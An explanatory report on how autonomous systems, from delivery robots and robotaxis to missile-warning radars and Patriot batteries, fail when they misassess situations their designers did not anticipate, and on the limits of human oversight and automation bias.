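# When autonomous systems meet situations their designers did not anticipate, and treat them as familiar

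## How control software prepares for situations, and how that fails

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts for a time without a person approving each action. Examples include autopilots, planetary landers, driverless taxis and software agents that operate computers for users. The designers cannot be there when the system acts, so they work out beforehand what kinds of situation it is likely to meet and fix an action for each kind, either by writing rules or by training the system on examples. An action fixed in this way is a *prepared response*.

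Eventually the system meets an *unanticipated situation*, one for which neither the designers nor the training data provided a suitable response. It may then act in a way that nobody specified, or it may mistake the situation for a familiar one and do harm by correctly carrying out the response designed for the familiar one. Both failures depend on how control software gets from sensor readings to an action.

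### From sensing to action

Control software runs in a loop. It reads its sensors, works out from the readings what kind of situation the system is in, selects the response for it, sends commands to motors, brakes or another program, and starts again, often many times a second. Working out the kind of situation is called *situation assessment*. Most problems start at this step, because a wrong assessment leads to the wrong response and the wrong commands.

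*Analogue-digital systems with modes of physical behaviour* (Beggs and Tucker, 2014) describes a driverless racing car whose programmers add to their list of situations as they notice gaps in it. They begin with three "modes", each a kind of situation with its own data and objectives: the car has the track to itself, is close to other cars, or is on a collision course. Then they consider a car that has come to rest, undamaged, on the grass verge. None of the three modes applies, so they add one for getting back onto the track. Later they realize that the speedometer might fail, and they add a mode in which the car slows down, keeps clear of the others and pulls off onto the grass. The software determines when to enter this mode by comparing the speedometer reading with the apparent movement of objects beside the track.

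*A model of systems with modes and mode transitions* (Beggs and Tucker, 2021) presents the loop as a program template in which the algorithm of the mode in control also checks whether that mode still fits. The algorithm requests fresh data, updates its picture of the system, scores that picture against the modes, sends its commands and computes which mode would now be best. If a trigger condition holds, it hands over control. If the handover fails, it raises an exception, which signals that normal processing cannot continue.

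In hand-written software, a programmer states the conditions, such as changing mode if the nearest car comes closer than a set distance. A reader can inspect these conditions and, with patience, find the sensor readings that satisfy none of them. A learned system instead uses a function fitted to examples. The most common learned assessor is a classifier, which takes an image or other input and returns a score for each label in its training data. Nobody wrote down the boundary between two labels, so it can't simply be looked up. Some learned systems use no labels and map sensor data directly to steering. The loop still describes these systems because they treat some inputs alike and others differently, though their classes have no names.

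Machine learning did not remove this difficulty. Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, describe "brittleness", the failure to produce reasonable results just beyond the edge of a system's expertise. They find it both in the expert systems of the 1980s, which ran on hand-written rules, and in systems trained on large amounts of data. Their evidence is a collection of blunders up to 2021, which shows that both designs have this weakness, but not how often it appears.

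### Three outcomes

Let $S$ be the set of all situations the system could meet, and $K = \{k_1, \dots, k_n\}$ the finite list of classes for which the designers prepared. The sensors turn a situation $s$ into an observation $h(s)$, and an assessor $A$ maps each observation to a class in $K$ or to the extra value "unknown". Every class $k$ has a response $R(k)$. The response $R(\text{unknown})$ is the *fallback*, the action the system takes when it determines that it cannot continue normally, such as stopping or calling a person. Let $S_k$ be the set of situations in which $R(k)$ is suitable. A situation is unanticipated if it lies outside all the sets $S_k$.

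These sets usually contain far more than the designers had in mind. "Stop and steer round it" is the right response to a wardrobe on the pavement even if nobody imagined one, which is why a finite list can work. The set $S$, however, is a notational convenience that nobody could write out. Beggs and Tucker (2021) doubt that such a set meaningfully exists for an autonomous vehicle in a city, and they give this as the reason for having modes.

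When an unanticipated situation arrives, one of three things happens:

1. The assessor returns "unknown" and the fallback runs.
2. The assessor returns nothing, because no branch of the program fits the observation. The behaviour is unspecified.
3. The assessor returns some prepared class $k$, and $R(k)$ runs although $s$ lies outside $S_k$. This is *misassessment*.

A plain classifier gives an answer for every input and has no "unknown" value, so it will misassess any unanticipated situation. No assessor of any kind can distinguish two situations that produce the same observation, so if they need different responses, at least one will get the wrong response.

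A hypothetical robot delivers parcels across a university campus, using a camera and a laser that measures the distance to the ground ahead. Its designers prepared it for three classes of situation. On a clear path it drives at walking pace, when it meets an obstacle it stops and steers round it, and when it meets a person it stops and waits until the person has moved. One morning a burst water main fills an underpass with forty centimetres of brown water, enough to ruin the batteries, and the robot has no good response.

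Suppose the designers made the assessor score each class and return "unknown" when no score reaches a threshold. The water resembles none of the three classes, so the scores stay below it, and the robot stops at the edge and sends a picture to an operator, who gives it another route. Designers hope for this outcome, but they also fixed the fallback in advance, and it can be wrong too. If the water is rising, a robot waiting at the edge floods anyway. In 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi carried out its fallback, pulling over to the kerb, with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

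Suppose the program consists of three hand-written conditions. "Clear path" requires the laser to find the ground within a few centimetres of its expected height, "obstacle" requires something that stands above the ground, and "person" requires the camera to detect one. Still water reflects the laser beam away, so no distance comes back and all three conditions are false. The programmer wrote no final "otherwise" to cover this case. The motors may hold their last command and drive the robot into the water, or the program may halt and leave the robot standing safely by luck. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on robots in power, water and transport networks, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) write that systems without an adequate rule may fail to act, revert to brittle routines, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically.

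Finally, suppose that a learned assessor works from the camera alone. The water is flat, smooth and about the colour of the path, so the assessor gives "clear path" a score of 0.9. The robot drives into the water at walking pace, and its log looks ordinary until the electronics fail. How much harm a misassessment does depends on which wrong class the assessor picks. If it had mistaken a passer-by's reflection for a person, the robot would have stood waiting and the parcel would have been late.

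In May 2026 the driverless-taxi company Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles after an empty one drove into a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road. According to the recall documents, as quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too deep to cross. Going by that wording, the software could detect the water but responded too weakly.

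### Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and a formula that breaks down

Donald Rumsfeld, then the American defence secretary, made the phrases "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" famous in 2002. In the 2014 paper, Beggs and Tucker give designers working definitions of both. A known unknown is an event that the software can handle because the designers knew it might happen and knew its approximate form. An unknown unknown is an event that they did not expect and have no software to handle. A rival car that joins the race late is a known unknown if the programmers allowed for adding cars.

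The definitions combine what designers expected with what the software can handle, but these can differ. An event that the designers foresaw but left out to save money fits neither definition, and neither does an unexpected event that an existing response happens to cover. The term "unanticipated situation", as defined above, depends only on whether a suitable response exists.

How could a running program tell that an unknown unknown is happening? Beggs and Tucker look for the answer in the formula that places the system among its modes. Suppose that mode $\alpha$ is in control, with a current picture $x$ of the system and current orders $o$ (a target temperature, say). An evaluation function $P_\alpha(\beta, x, o)$ gives each mode $\beta$ a number between 0 and 1 for how well $\beta$ could run the system. The designers fix two thresholds, $0 < p_{\text{low}} < p_{\text{high}} < 1$. A score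 above $p_{\text{high}}$ means that the mode models the state well, and a score above $p_{\text{low}}$ that it does so adequately. As long as $\alpha$'s own score stays above $p_{\text{high}}$, it keeps control. Otherwise the program computes

$$N_\alpha(x,o) = \frac{\sum_{\beta:\,P_\alpha(\beta,x,o) > p_{\text{low}}} \left(P_\alpha(\beta,x,o) - p_{\text{low}}\right) v_\beta}{\sum_{\beta:\,P_\alpha(\beta,x,o) > p_{\text{low}}} \left(P_\alpha(\beta,x,o) - p_{\text{low}}\right)}$$

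Here $v_\beta$ is a corner of a geometrical figure with one corner for each mode. A line joins two corners if the designers accepted that both modes can apply at once, a filled triangle joins three, and so on. The formula discards every mode that scores no higher than $p_{\text{low}}$ and takes a weighted average of the remaining modes' corners. The result is normally a point in the figure.

Suppose the delivery robot's $p_{\text{low}}$ is 0.2 and a litter bin stands half across the path, so that "clear path" scores 0.7, "obstacle" 0.3 and "person" 0.1. "Person" drops out because its score is below the threshold. The remaining weights are 0.5 and 0.1, which put the point on the line between "clear path" and "obstacle", five-sixths of the way towards "clear path". At the flooded underpass, the scores are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. No mode passes the threshold, so both sums are empty and the formula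 becomes zero divided by zero. Beggs and Tucker call this breakdown *partiality*. Because $p_{\text{low}}$ is greater than zero, the low scores can still be used to rank the modes. They suggest choosing the best of these poor options under more cautious instructions, with a preference for modes that lie few lines away from the last one that fitted, and warning people or another system if no known mode soon fits again.

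The other breakdown is called *contradiction*. Some modes pass the threshold, but the designers never accepted that they could apply together. Suppose the water reflects a pedestrian on the bank, and "clear path" and "person" both score 0.5. The formula returns the midpoint between those two corners, where the figure has no line. The paper's example is a military aircraft that picks up a new radar contact, which may be hostile or civilian. The data fit both, but the contact cannot be both. The contact itself may be ordinary. The problem is a lack of information, so the software should request more.

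Beggs and Tucker sketch several policies for what the aircraft should do in the meantime. It could act on the more likely reading, even if that means firing missiles, or act on it under a standing order not to fire. The engineers could design the scoring so that "civilian" outranks "hostile" whenever "civilian" is plausible. Or they could ask each mode's design team beforehand what orders it would want if its mode might not apply, and issue all of those orders together. Beggs and Tucker concede that rigging the scores is a little odd, because engineers who foresaw the conflict well enough to do that could have written code to handle it directly.

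Both breakdowns give designers a useful signal of trouble that would otherwise go unnoticed, and designers can attach a fallback to it. But the signal depends on scores that the software computes from its own picture of the world. If the flood scores 0.9 as a clear path and the other classes score close to zero, the formula returns the corner for "clear path", which is a regular value. Beggs and Tucker claim only that the breakdowns indicate an "observed" unknown unknown, and a confident misassessment is an unobserved one. Their definition of a robust system has the same weakness, because it requires that some mode always score above $p_{\text{high}}$, and a system whose assessor scores everything high would satisfy it.

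In their 2021 paper, Beggs and Tucker set two levels of confidence in the current mode, a comfort level and a lower panic level. Between the two, the software should look for a wider mode that takes more factors into account. Below the panic level the search becomes urgent, but the current mode's calculations are no longer guaranteed, including its estimate of where to go next. Their example is a pendulum controller that uses the formula for small swings. As the swings grow, the formula becomes less accurate, and the controller has to flag the problem while its calculations are still roughly right.

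### Why the list is never complete

One might answer that designers should simply prepare for more. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, give five reasons why they will never have prepared for everything:

1. People will invent new objects and systems after the system goes into service, and its owners may not install the updates that deal with them.
2. Developers leave out some less likely events to save time and money, and rely on mitigating factors such as help from people nearby.
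3. Successful systems spread around the world, into places that the developers did not know or consider.
4. Rich surroundings contain so many variables and actors that no testing or verification tool can work through the combinations.
5. Criminals and other attackers look for vulnerabilities, which are exactly the things the developers did not expect.

These arguments come from a position paper that has no count of how many failures each reason explains, and some are stronger than others. The developers could prepare for any single event they had left out because of cost, if they were willing to pay. The problem of combinations is harder to overcome. Thirty yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness and roadworks, give more than a billion combinations. Many of these call for the same response, so the figure overstates the work, but a designer cannot check every combination to find the ones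 that need a different response.

Marron and colleagues also define an object, event or state as unexpected for a system if the system has no representation of the concept it belongs to, or has one but cannot connect the thing to it at run time. The flood is unexpected for the delivery robot because the robot has no representation of "flood". A person in a carnival costume might be unexpected even though the robot has a representation of "person". Marron and colleagues argue that software that can record an object only as a member of a class is liable to misclassify an unexpected object or drop it. They would prefer software to record properties separately from classes. The robot could then record "flat, reflective, no distance reading" even when no class fits, and follow one of their proposed design principles by slowing down when it cannot tell what is happening.

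Engineers usually restrict the conditions in which a system operates instead of lengthening the list of situations it is prepared for. For road vehicles, the permitted conditions are called the *operational design domain*. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), which takes its wording from the engineering standard SAE J3016, defines the domain as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These can include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic and road. A narrow domain might include only access-controlled freeways with slow traffic, fair weather and good lane markings. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a draft United Nations regulation requires manufacturers to describe a domain's geographic limits, roads,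 weather, lighting and other road users. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for such vehicles in June 2026.

Describing the domain is easier than recognizing when a vehicle has left it. Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle should operate safely inside its domain, detect when the conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state. It can do this by handing control back to a human driver or by reaching a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state intended as its fallback. Detecting the change in conditions is itself a form of situation assessment, so it can fail in all the ways described above.

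The domain also depends on a list of attributes that people drew up. The flooded underpass is on the robot's permitted route, and the robot reaches it in daylight and dry weather. Every listed condition is met, but the robot still has no suitable response. A rule against working in heavy rain would have kept it away from most floods, but not from one caused by a burst water main.

### Neighbouring faults

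Several other faults could put the same robot in the water. Sharma and Pursiainen sort vulnerabilities by origin. Hostile interference and changeable surroundings are external, while failed sensors, worn hardware and software defects are internal. In mixed cases, outside pressure exploits an internal weakness. Any of these can lead to a wrong response, so the outcome alone does not identify the fault.

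A broken sensor supplies bad data, so even a sound assessor misjudges the situation. The failure is itself an unanticipated situation unless the designers prepared for it, as the racing-car programmers did for the speedometer, by making it one more class with its own response. In a borderline case that Beggs and Tucker imagine in the 2014 paper, a sensor specified for cool temperatures is used on a very hot day and may give a misleading reading although nothing has broken.

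A coding error is a departure from the specification. For example, the designers wrote "stop at deep water" and a programmer reversed the comparison. In pure cases of the problem this report covers, the program follows its specification, but the specification doesn't cover the situation. Engineers call this kind of hazard a *functional insufficiency*. The missing "otherwise" in the robot's program is a coding error if the specification required a fallback for all other inputs, and a functional insufficiency if the specification didn't mention them.

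An attacker creates the unanticipated situation on purpose, so a combination of conditions too rare to prepare for in ordinary use is no longer rare once someone benefits from causing it. Designers can prepare for some attacks as they do for weather. Beggs and Tucker suggest that the sensor interface pass warning flags, such as "authentication error" and "cyber attack", to the control software. If an attack raises no flag, the software receives false data without any warning.

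If the objective is wrong, the robot can fail even when every step of the loop works. The robot recognises deep water and drives in anyway, because its designers penalised late parcels heavily but set no penalty for ruined batteries. An objective can also work well in every situation its designers considered and fail only in one they did not. Marron and colleagues describe an autonomous taxi whose goal is to carry passengers between two points. When a major breakdown or traffic jam makes the trip impossible, that goal gives the taxi no reason to do anything but abort and abandon the passenger, whereas a person driving a friend through a foreign city would look for another way to get there. Objectives can also distort the assessment itself. In Beggs and Tucker's formula, every score depends partly on the current orders, so a badly chosen order can lead to the wrong mode even when the sensors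 and code work perfectly.

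## Missile warning and air defence, 1960 to 2003

From the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union built radars, and later satellites, whose computers sorted readings that meant a missile attack from those that did not. Designers meant the computers to handle the cases they had listed and an officer on duty to judge the rest. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, still took this view in 1980 after a run of false alarms. He advised President Carter that more false alerts might come and that "human safeguards" would contain them, according to papers in the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012).

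### Why a machine needed a person beside it

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, had already worked out how having few responses limits a controller. His *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) contains the *law of requisite variety*. Ashby's argument uses a table with a row for each disturbance a controller may face and a column for each response it can make. Each cell holds the resulting outcome. He assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so different disturbances met with the same response lead to different outcomes.

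Take 12 disturbances and 4 responses. A given outcome can appear at most once in each column and so at most four times in the whole table. The controller picks one cell in each of the 12 rows. Since no outcome can fill more than four of those rows, the controller ends up with at least 12 ÷ 4 = 3 distinct outcomes, however cleverly it chooses. In general,

$$V_{\text{outcomes}} \ge \frac{V_{\text{disturbances}}}{V_{\text{responses}}}$$

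where $V$ stands for the number of distinct kinds. If only one outcome is acceptable, at least eight of the 12 disturbances end badly. To hold to that one outcome throughout, the controller needs 12 responses.

The law depends heavily on the assumption about columns. The delivery robot's "stop and steer round it" ends the same way for a wardrobe and a litter bin, so Ashby's law counts them as one disturbance. The law also describes the best case, in which the controller knows which disturbance it faces. A controller that misidentifies the disturbance does worse than the bound. Still, the law gives a reason for putting an officer next to the computer, since a person can invent responses that no designer listed. That only helps if the officer realizes that the machine is wrong and has time to act.

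In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who gave cybernetics its name, warned that machines carry out the purpose people put into them even when it differs from what people intended. He compared them to the magic charm in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. A person who can interrupt the machine can correct such a mistake, but Wiener worried that fast machines might finish before anyone had the information to interrupt them. Five months later, the American air defence command faced a practical test of this problem with a new radar.

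### The Moon, a simulated attack and sunlight on clouds

On 5 October 1960, a radar at Thule in Greenland, used to detect missiles coming over the Arctic, picked up the rising Moon. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, received a warning of a massive Soviet attack, with a certainty of 99.9 percent according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015). The radar's designers had assumed that a large object coming over the horizon in that direction would be a missile, and they had not thought of lunar echoes.

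A radar works out distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds, and by then a radar that sends many pulses a second has sent dozens more. If its computer matches the echo to one of the later pulses, it calculates a distance of thousands of kilometres instead of hundreds of thousands. The 99.9 percent figure could not have accounted for the possibility that the echo came from the Moon, because the Moon was not on the list of possible sources.

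Accounts differ on who noticed. In some that Wright has read, the officers calmly checked the system, and in others there was "a sense of panic". In Scripps News' *That One Time The Moon Nearly Sparked Nuclear War*, NORAD followed procedure and called Greenland to have someone check the radar. *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, from the popular history site Today I Found Out, credits an officer named Slemon, who reasoned that the Soviets would not bomb their own leader. Nikita Khrushchev was in New York that week for the United Nations. The Slemon story is weakly sourced, but it shows the sort of fact that an officer could use and the radar's computer could not. Within a few weeks scientists had a reliable fix, and the Moon was added to the list.

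On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data passed into the live warning display, causing a false alarm. The National Security Archive calls newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape a distortion, since NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The designers had assumed that all data on the display came from the sensors. Given that assumption, the system classified its input correctly, because the data described an attack. In 2026, AI agents made the reverse mistake and took real systems for an exercise.

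The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war, without the president on board. Officers then compared the display with the sensors, which showed nothing. The Union of Concerned Scientists puts the interval at six minutes. When Senator Gary Hart later asked NORAD's staff why nobody had informed the president, they said they had thought a false alarm highly probable almost from the start. His question gave them some reason to stress their early doubts.

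Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a telephone call reporting 2,200 missiles on the night of the 1979 false alarm. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute from waking the president when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. Kimball (2019) dates the call to another false alarm, on 3 June 1980, so it is safer not to count it as part of the 1979 episode.

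In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO, Congress's audit agency, judged that the 1979 failure could have been prevented. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but had been refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, it built a test site away from the live system. GAO was less hopeful about preventing errors in which sensors detect something real but misread it, as one radar did with a Soviet training launch in March 1980. It wrote that such errors could recur because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

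On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported five incoming American missiles. To avoid reflections, its designers had the satellites watch the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rocket's exhaust would show up against dark space instead of the sunlit Earth. That night sunlight reflected off clouds at an angle the designers had not allowed for, and the system classified the reflections as launches.

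Doctrine required Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, to report an attack to his superiors. He thought that no American first strike would consist of five missiles and that the new computer system was probably at fault, so he reported a malfunction (Scharre, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, 2016). The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) claims that only his doubt stopped a retaliatory launch. Scharre more cautiously says that nobody knows what headquarters would have done if Petrov had reported an attack. Scharre's claim is easier to defend, because other people stood between Petrov and a launch and any of them might have had the same doubt. But relations were bad enough that autumn that it would have been risky to rely on that.

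### Why almost every alarm is false

Petrov could have defended his decision with arithmetic as well as strategy. The following figures are invented. Suppose that the chance of a real attack in any given hour is one in a million, that the system detects a real attack 99 percent of the time, and that it gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the hours without one. The probability that an alarm is true is then

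$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99 \times 10^{-6}}{0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 0.001 \times (1 - 10^{-6})} \approx 0.001$$

or about 0.1 percent. Over a billion hours there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the system would catch 990, and about a million false alarms. A system can be right 99.9 percent of the time and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm.

If a second sensor has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are unrelated, the probability of an attack rises to about 49 percent when it also reports one and falls to about one in 100,000 when it reports nothing. The American system used this principle. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars detected the missile itself. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described this as a fundamental feature of the design in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.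 But the benefit depends on the errors being unrelated, and simulated data that enters the system after the sensors can imitate reports from both at once.

Hart and Goldwater also report how often officers had to use their judgement. In 1979 the command posts held 78 conferences to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America, and in the first half of 1980 they held another 69. None concerned an actual attack. Another 3,703 routine conferences in the same eighteen months dealt with other launches, natural heat sources and changes to the sensors. NORAD could have cut these numbers by making the system less sensitive, but this would have made it more likely to miss a real launch.

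The officers therefore had constant practice in judging alarms to be false, but none in judging one to be real. This habit is mostly healthy for warning duty, but an air defence crew that waits for confirmation may be killed or lose its radar when the first real missile arrives.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions, and the prepared response to such a missile was to shoot it down.

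The battery could not fire without a person's approval. Its crew saw a missile symbol coming towards them, got no friendly response when their equipment interrogated the track, and had about a minute to decide. They fired, believing they were defending themselves.

The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence summarized in 2004, traced the Patriot's misclassification of the Tornado to several causes. The system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit many such weapons around the world, and could have been limited to those Iraq might use. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without its crew knowing. The Patriot battery was operating without its full communications equipment, so it lacked the wider picture of the air traffic. Training had taught the battery's crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had taught them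 little about recognizing a false alarm. The board thought that if the battery's crew had held their fire a little longer, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

An inquiry by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concentrated on the identification equipment. In the passages Scharre quotes, the board found that the equipment had "performed very poorly", that exercises had shown the problem many times, and that nobody had pressed for a proper repair. The board also objected to largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft, and wanted operators to take a larger part.

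John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot for years, focused mainly on the operators. He described an "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation", through which operators in effect hand control to the machine. An internal Army investigation reached a similar conclusion about the culture of the Patriot units. On this view, requiring a person to press the button was not enough, because that person had no independent grounds for refusing.

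Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by putting the batteries on standby to prevent automatic launches. On 2 April a Patriot display showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because radars in an unusual arrangement were interfering with one another. The operator brought the battery to "ready" so that it could fire if necessary. The battery was in an automatic firing mode, which the operator either did not know or had forgotten, so it fired immediately. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why it headed for that aircraft. Standby failed as a safeguard because the commanders had not considered how it would combine with the automatic firing mode.

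These two shootdowns made up 18 percent of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign. Sixty batteries were on duty while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. The error rate was therefore tiny per observation but very high per launch. As in the invented calculation, when hostile missiles are rare and friendly aircraft are common, many of the targets that even a very accurate classifier labels hostile will be friendly.

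### What people are bad at, and what they did well

Twenty years before the Patriot accidents, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why operators end up in this position. *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about industrial plants and aircraft, but its argument also applies to air defence. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate every task they can specify. This leaves operators with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, including the hardest cases. Operators must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

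Bainbridge pointed out that people do both jobs badly. Experiments on vigilance had found that even a motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Skills fade without use, so an operator who rarely controls the process by hand will be out of practice when it goes wrong. If the designers introduced a computer because it decides faster and from more data than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. She concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

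Later experiments tested over-trust directly. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared participants in a simulated flight task who had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid with others who had none. When the aid failed to point out an event, participants using it were more likely to miss the event than those working alone. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. The participants were students and no lives were at stake, so the size of the effect may differ for a trained crew. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a review for the United Nations research institute UNIDIR, finds the same bias behind accidents in fields from aviation to clinical decision support, which suggests that training does not remove it.

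People did, however, stop the false alarms. The best-documented case occurred on 3 June 1980. At about 2:26 in the morning, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The command sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. A failed 46-cent chip was randomly writing the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. NORAD's routine line checks used the same format as real attack messages, so a single wrong digit could make a test look like a warning of an attack.

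Within minutes the officers decided that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The senators concluded that the electronics had failed but "the human part correctly evaluated it". NORAD changed the format of its line checks, and Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' before alerting the bombers.

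This is evidence for human judgement, but only where people had information that the machine lacked. The officers of 1980 had a second source of data, several minutes, and colleagues to telephone. Petrov had reason to think the reported attack made no sense. The Patriot crew had about a minute, poor communications with everyone else, and identification equipment whose lack of a response seemed to confirm the machine's classification.

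Others doubted that the record was as reassuring as officials claimed. In work summarized by the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same alerts could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. In 1985 GAO wrote that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and it reported that false events had continued after repairs costing more than $16 million. The cases available for study are also a biased sample. No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch, so in every case somebody stopped the alarm or it ended by itself, and we cannot use these cases to estimate how often judgement would fail.

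Hart and Goldwater also asked whether officers busy tracing stray data could have dealt with a real attack that began in the meantime, and whether anyone could write checklists for every possible scenario. The second question is Ashby's problem again, with the officers as the controller.

### Autonomous weapons and the argument about accidents

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. Much of the debate concerns law and morality, but Scharre, who directed a programme on future warfare at the Center for a New American Security, asked what happens when a lawful weapon of this kind fails. He focused on how much damage it can do before a person can correct it. That depends on its warhead and surroundings, how fast and how far it operates, how much ammunition it carries, and how long a person takes to notice and intervene.

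He compares weapons that attack radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Israeli Harpy circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dives on any radar it finds. If both mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy is more likely to come across one, but it can destroy only one. A hypothetical drone with the same sensor and several missiles could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out. If a person had to approve each shot, that person would have a chance to stop the drone after its first mistake.

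The Patriot is an awkward example for this argument, since people were in control on both occasions. Scharre answers that they could halt the system after each error, which kept two mistakes from becoming twenty. That seems right, but the second shootdown still came nine days after the first, and in between a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. The people in control limited the damage from each failure but did not find the cause in time to prevent the next one.

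Scharre also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of *normal accidents*. Perrow held that accidents are inevitable when a system's parts interact in ways nobody can trace and one failure sets off the next too quickly for people to respond. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and its indicator light failed too, so the operators did not discover the problem for two hours and twenty minutes. An official might accept a weapon that proves safe in 9,999 of 10,000 tests, but over millions of encounters with friendly forces it would still cause hundreds of accidents.

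Even if accidents are inevitable, some organizations have made them very rare. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict programme of design checks and testing, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under the programme. Scharre accepts this record but doubts that many armed forces could copy the programme for every autonomous weapon. An enemy would also search for conditions in which the weapon fails, a threat that a submarine's pipework does not face in peacetime.

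His better argument is that thousands of copies of one program can make the same mistake in the same way at the same moment, which thousands of soldiers are unlikely to do. This holds even if an autonomous weapon errs less often than a person.

Scharre proposes combining human judgement with automation. His example is an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells around air bases. It plots zones round friendly aircraft where it must not fire, and an operator then confirms each target. UNIDIR doubts that such teams are enough. Automation can make the operator's job harder, because the operator has to follow what the machine is doing as well as events outside. Safety features can cause accidents by adding hidden interactions and by encouraging people to take more risks. Machine-learned software makes this worse, because its operators do not fully understand how it reaches an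 answer. Scharre and UNIDIR agree about most of the dangers, but differ over whether good design and training can keep the operator's judgement independent. The Patriot record supports UNIDIR's view when operators have little time to decide, and the record of the warning centres in 1979 and 1980 supports Scharre's when they have more.

Supporters of such weapons reply that people are a poor standard of safety. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in 2015 that robots might reduce civilian casualties, since a robot need not shoot first to protect itself and does not act out of fear or revenge. Scharre also accepts a practical case for autonomy in defence. At least 30 countries have systems that can fire at incoming rockets and missiles unless a person intervenes, because a large salvo would overwhelm any crew that had to approve each shot. These systems guard staffed bases, ships and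 vehicles, where people can physically switch them off. He finds the case for fully autonomous attack much weaker, and says that jamming rarely cuts all communication, so a person in a nearby aircraft could often still approve targets. Others whom UNIDIR cites think that states will not give up the technology whatever the risks, and should manage it instead.

Arkin's claim about what robots could do assumes that they identify targets reliably, which is the point in dispute. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) object that a long war changes the things a classifier was trained on, including uniforms, so a classifier that was accurate before deployment may not remain so. Their other examples are hypothetical, and some assume machines much more capable than a radar-hunting drone.

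The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

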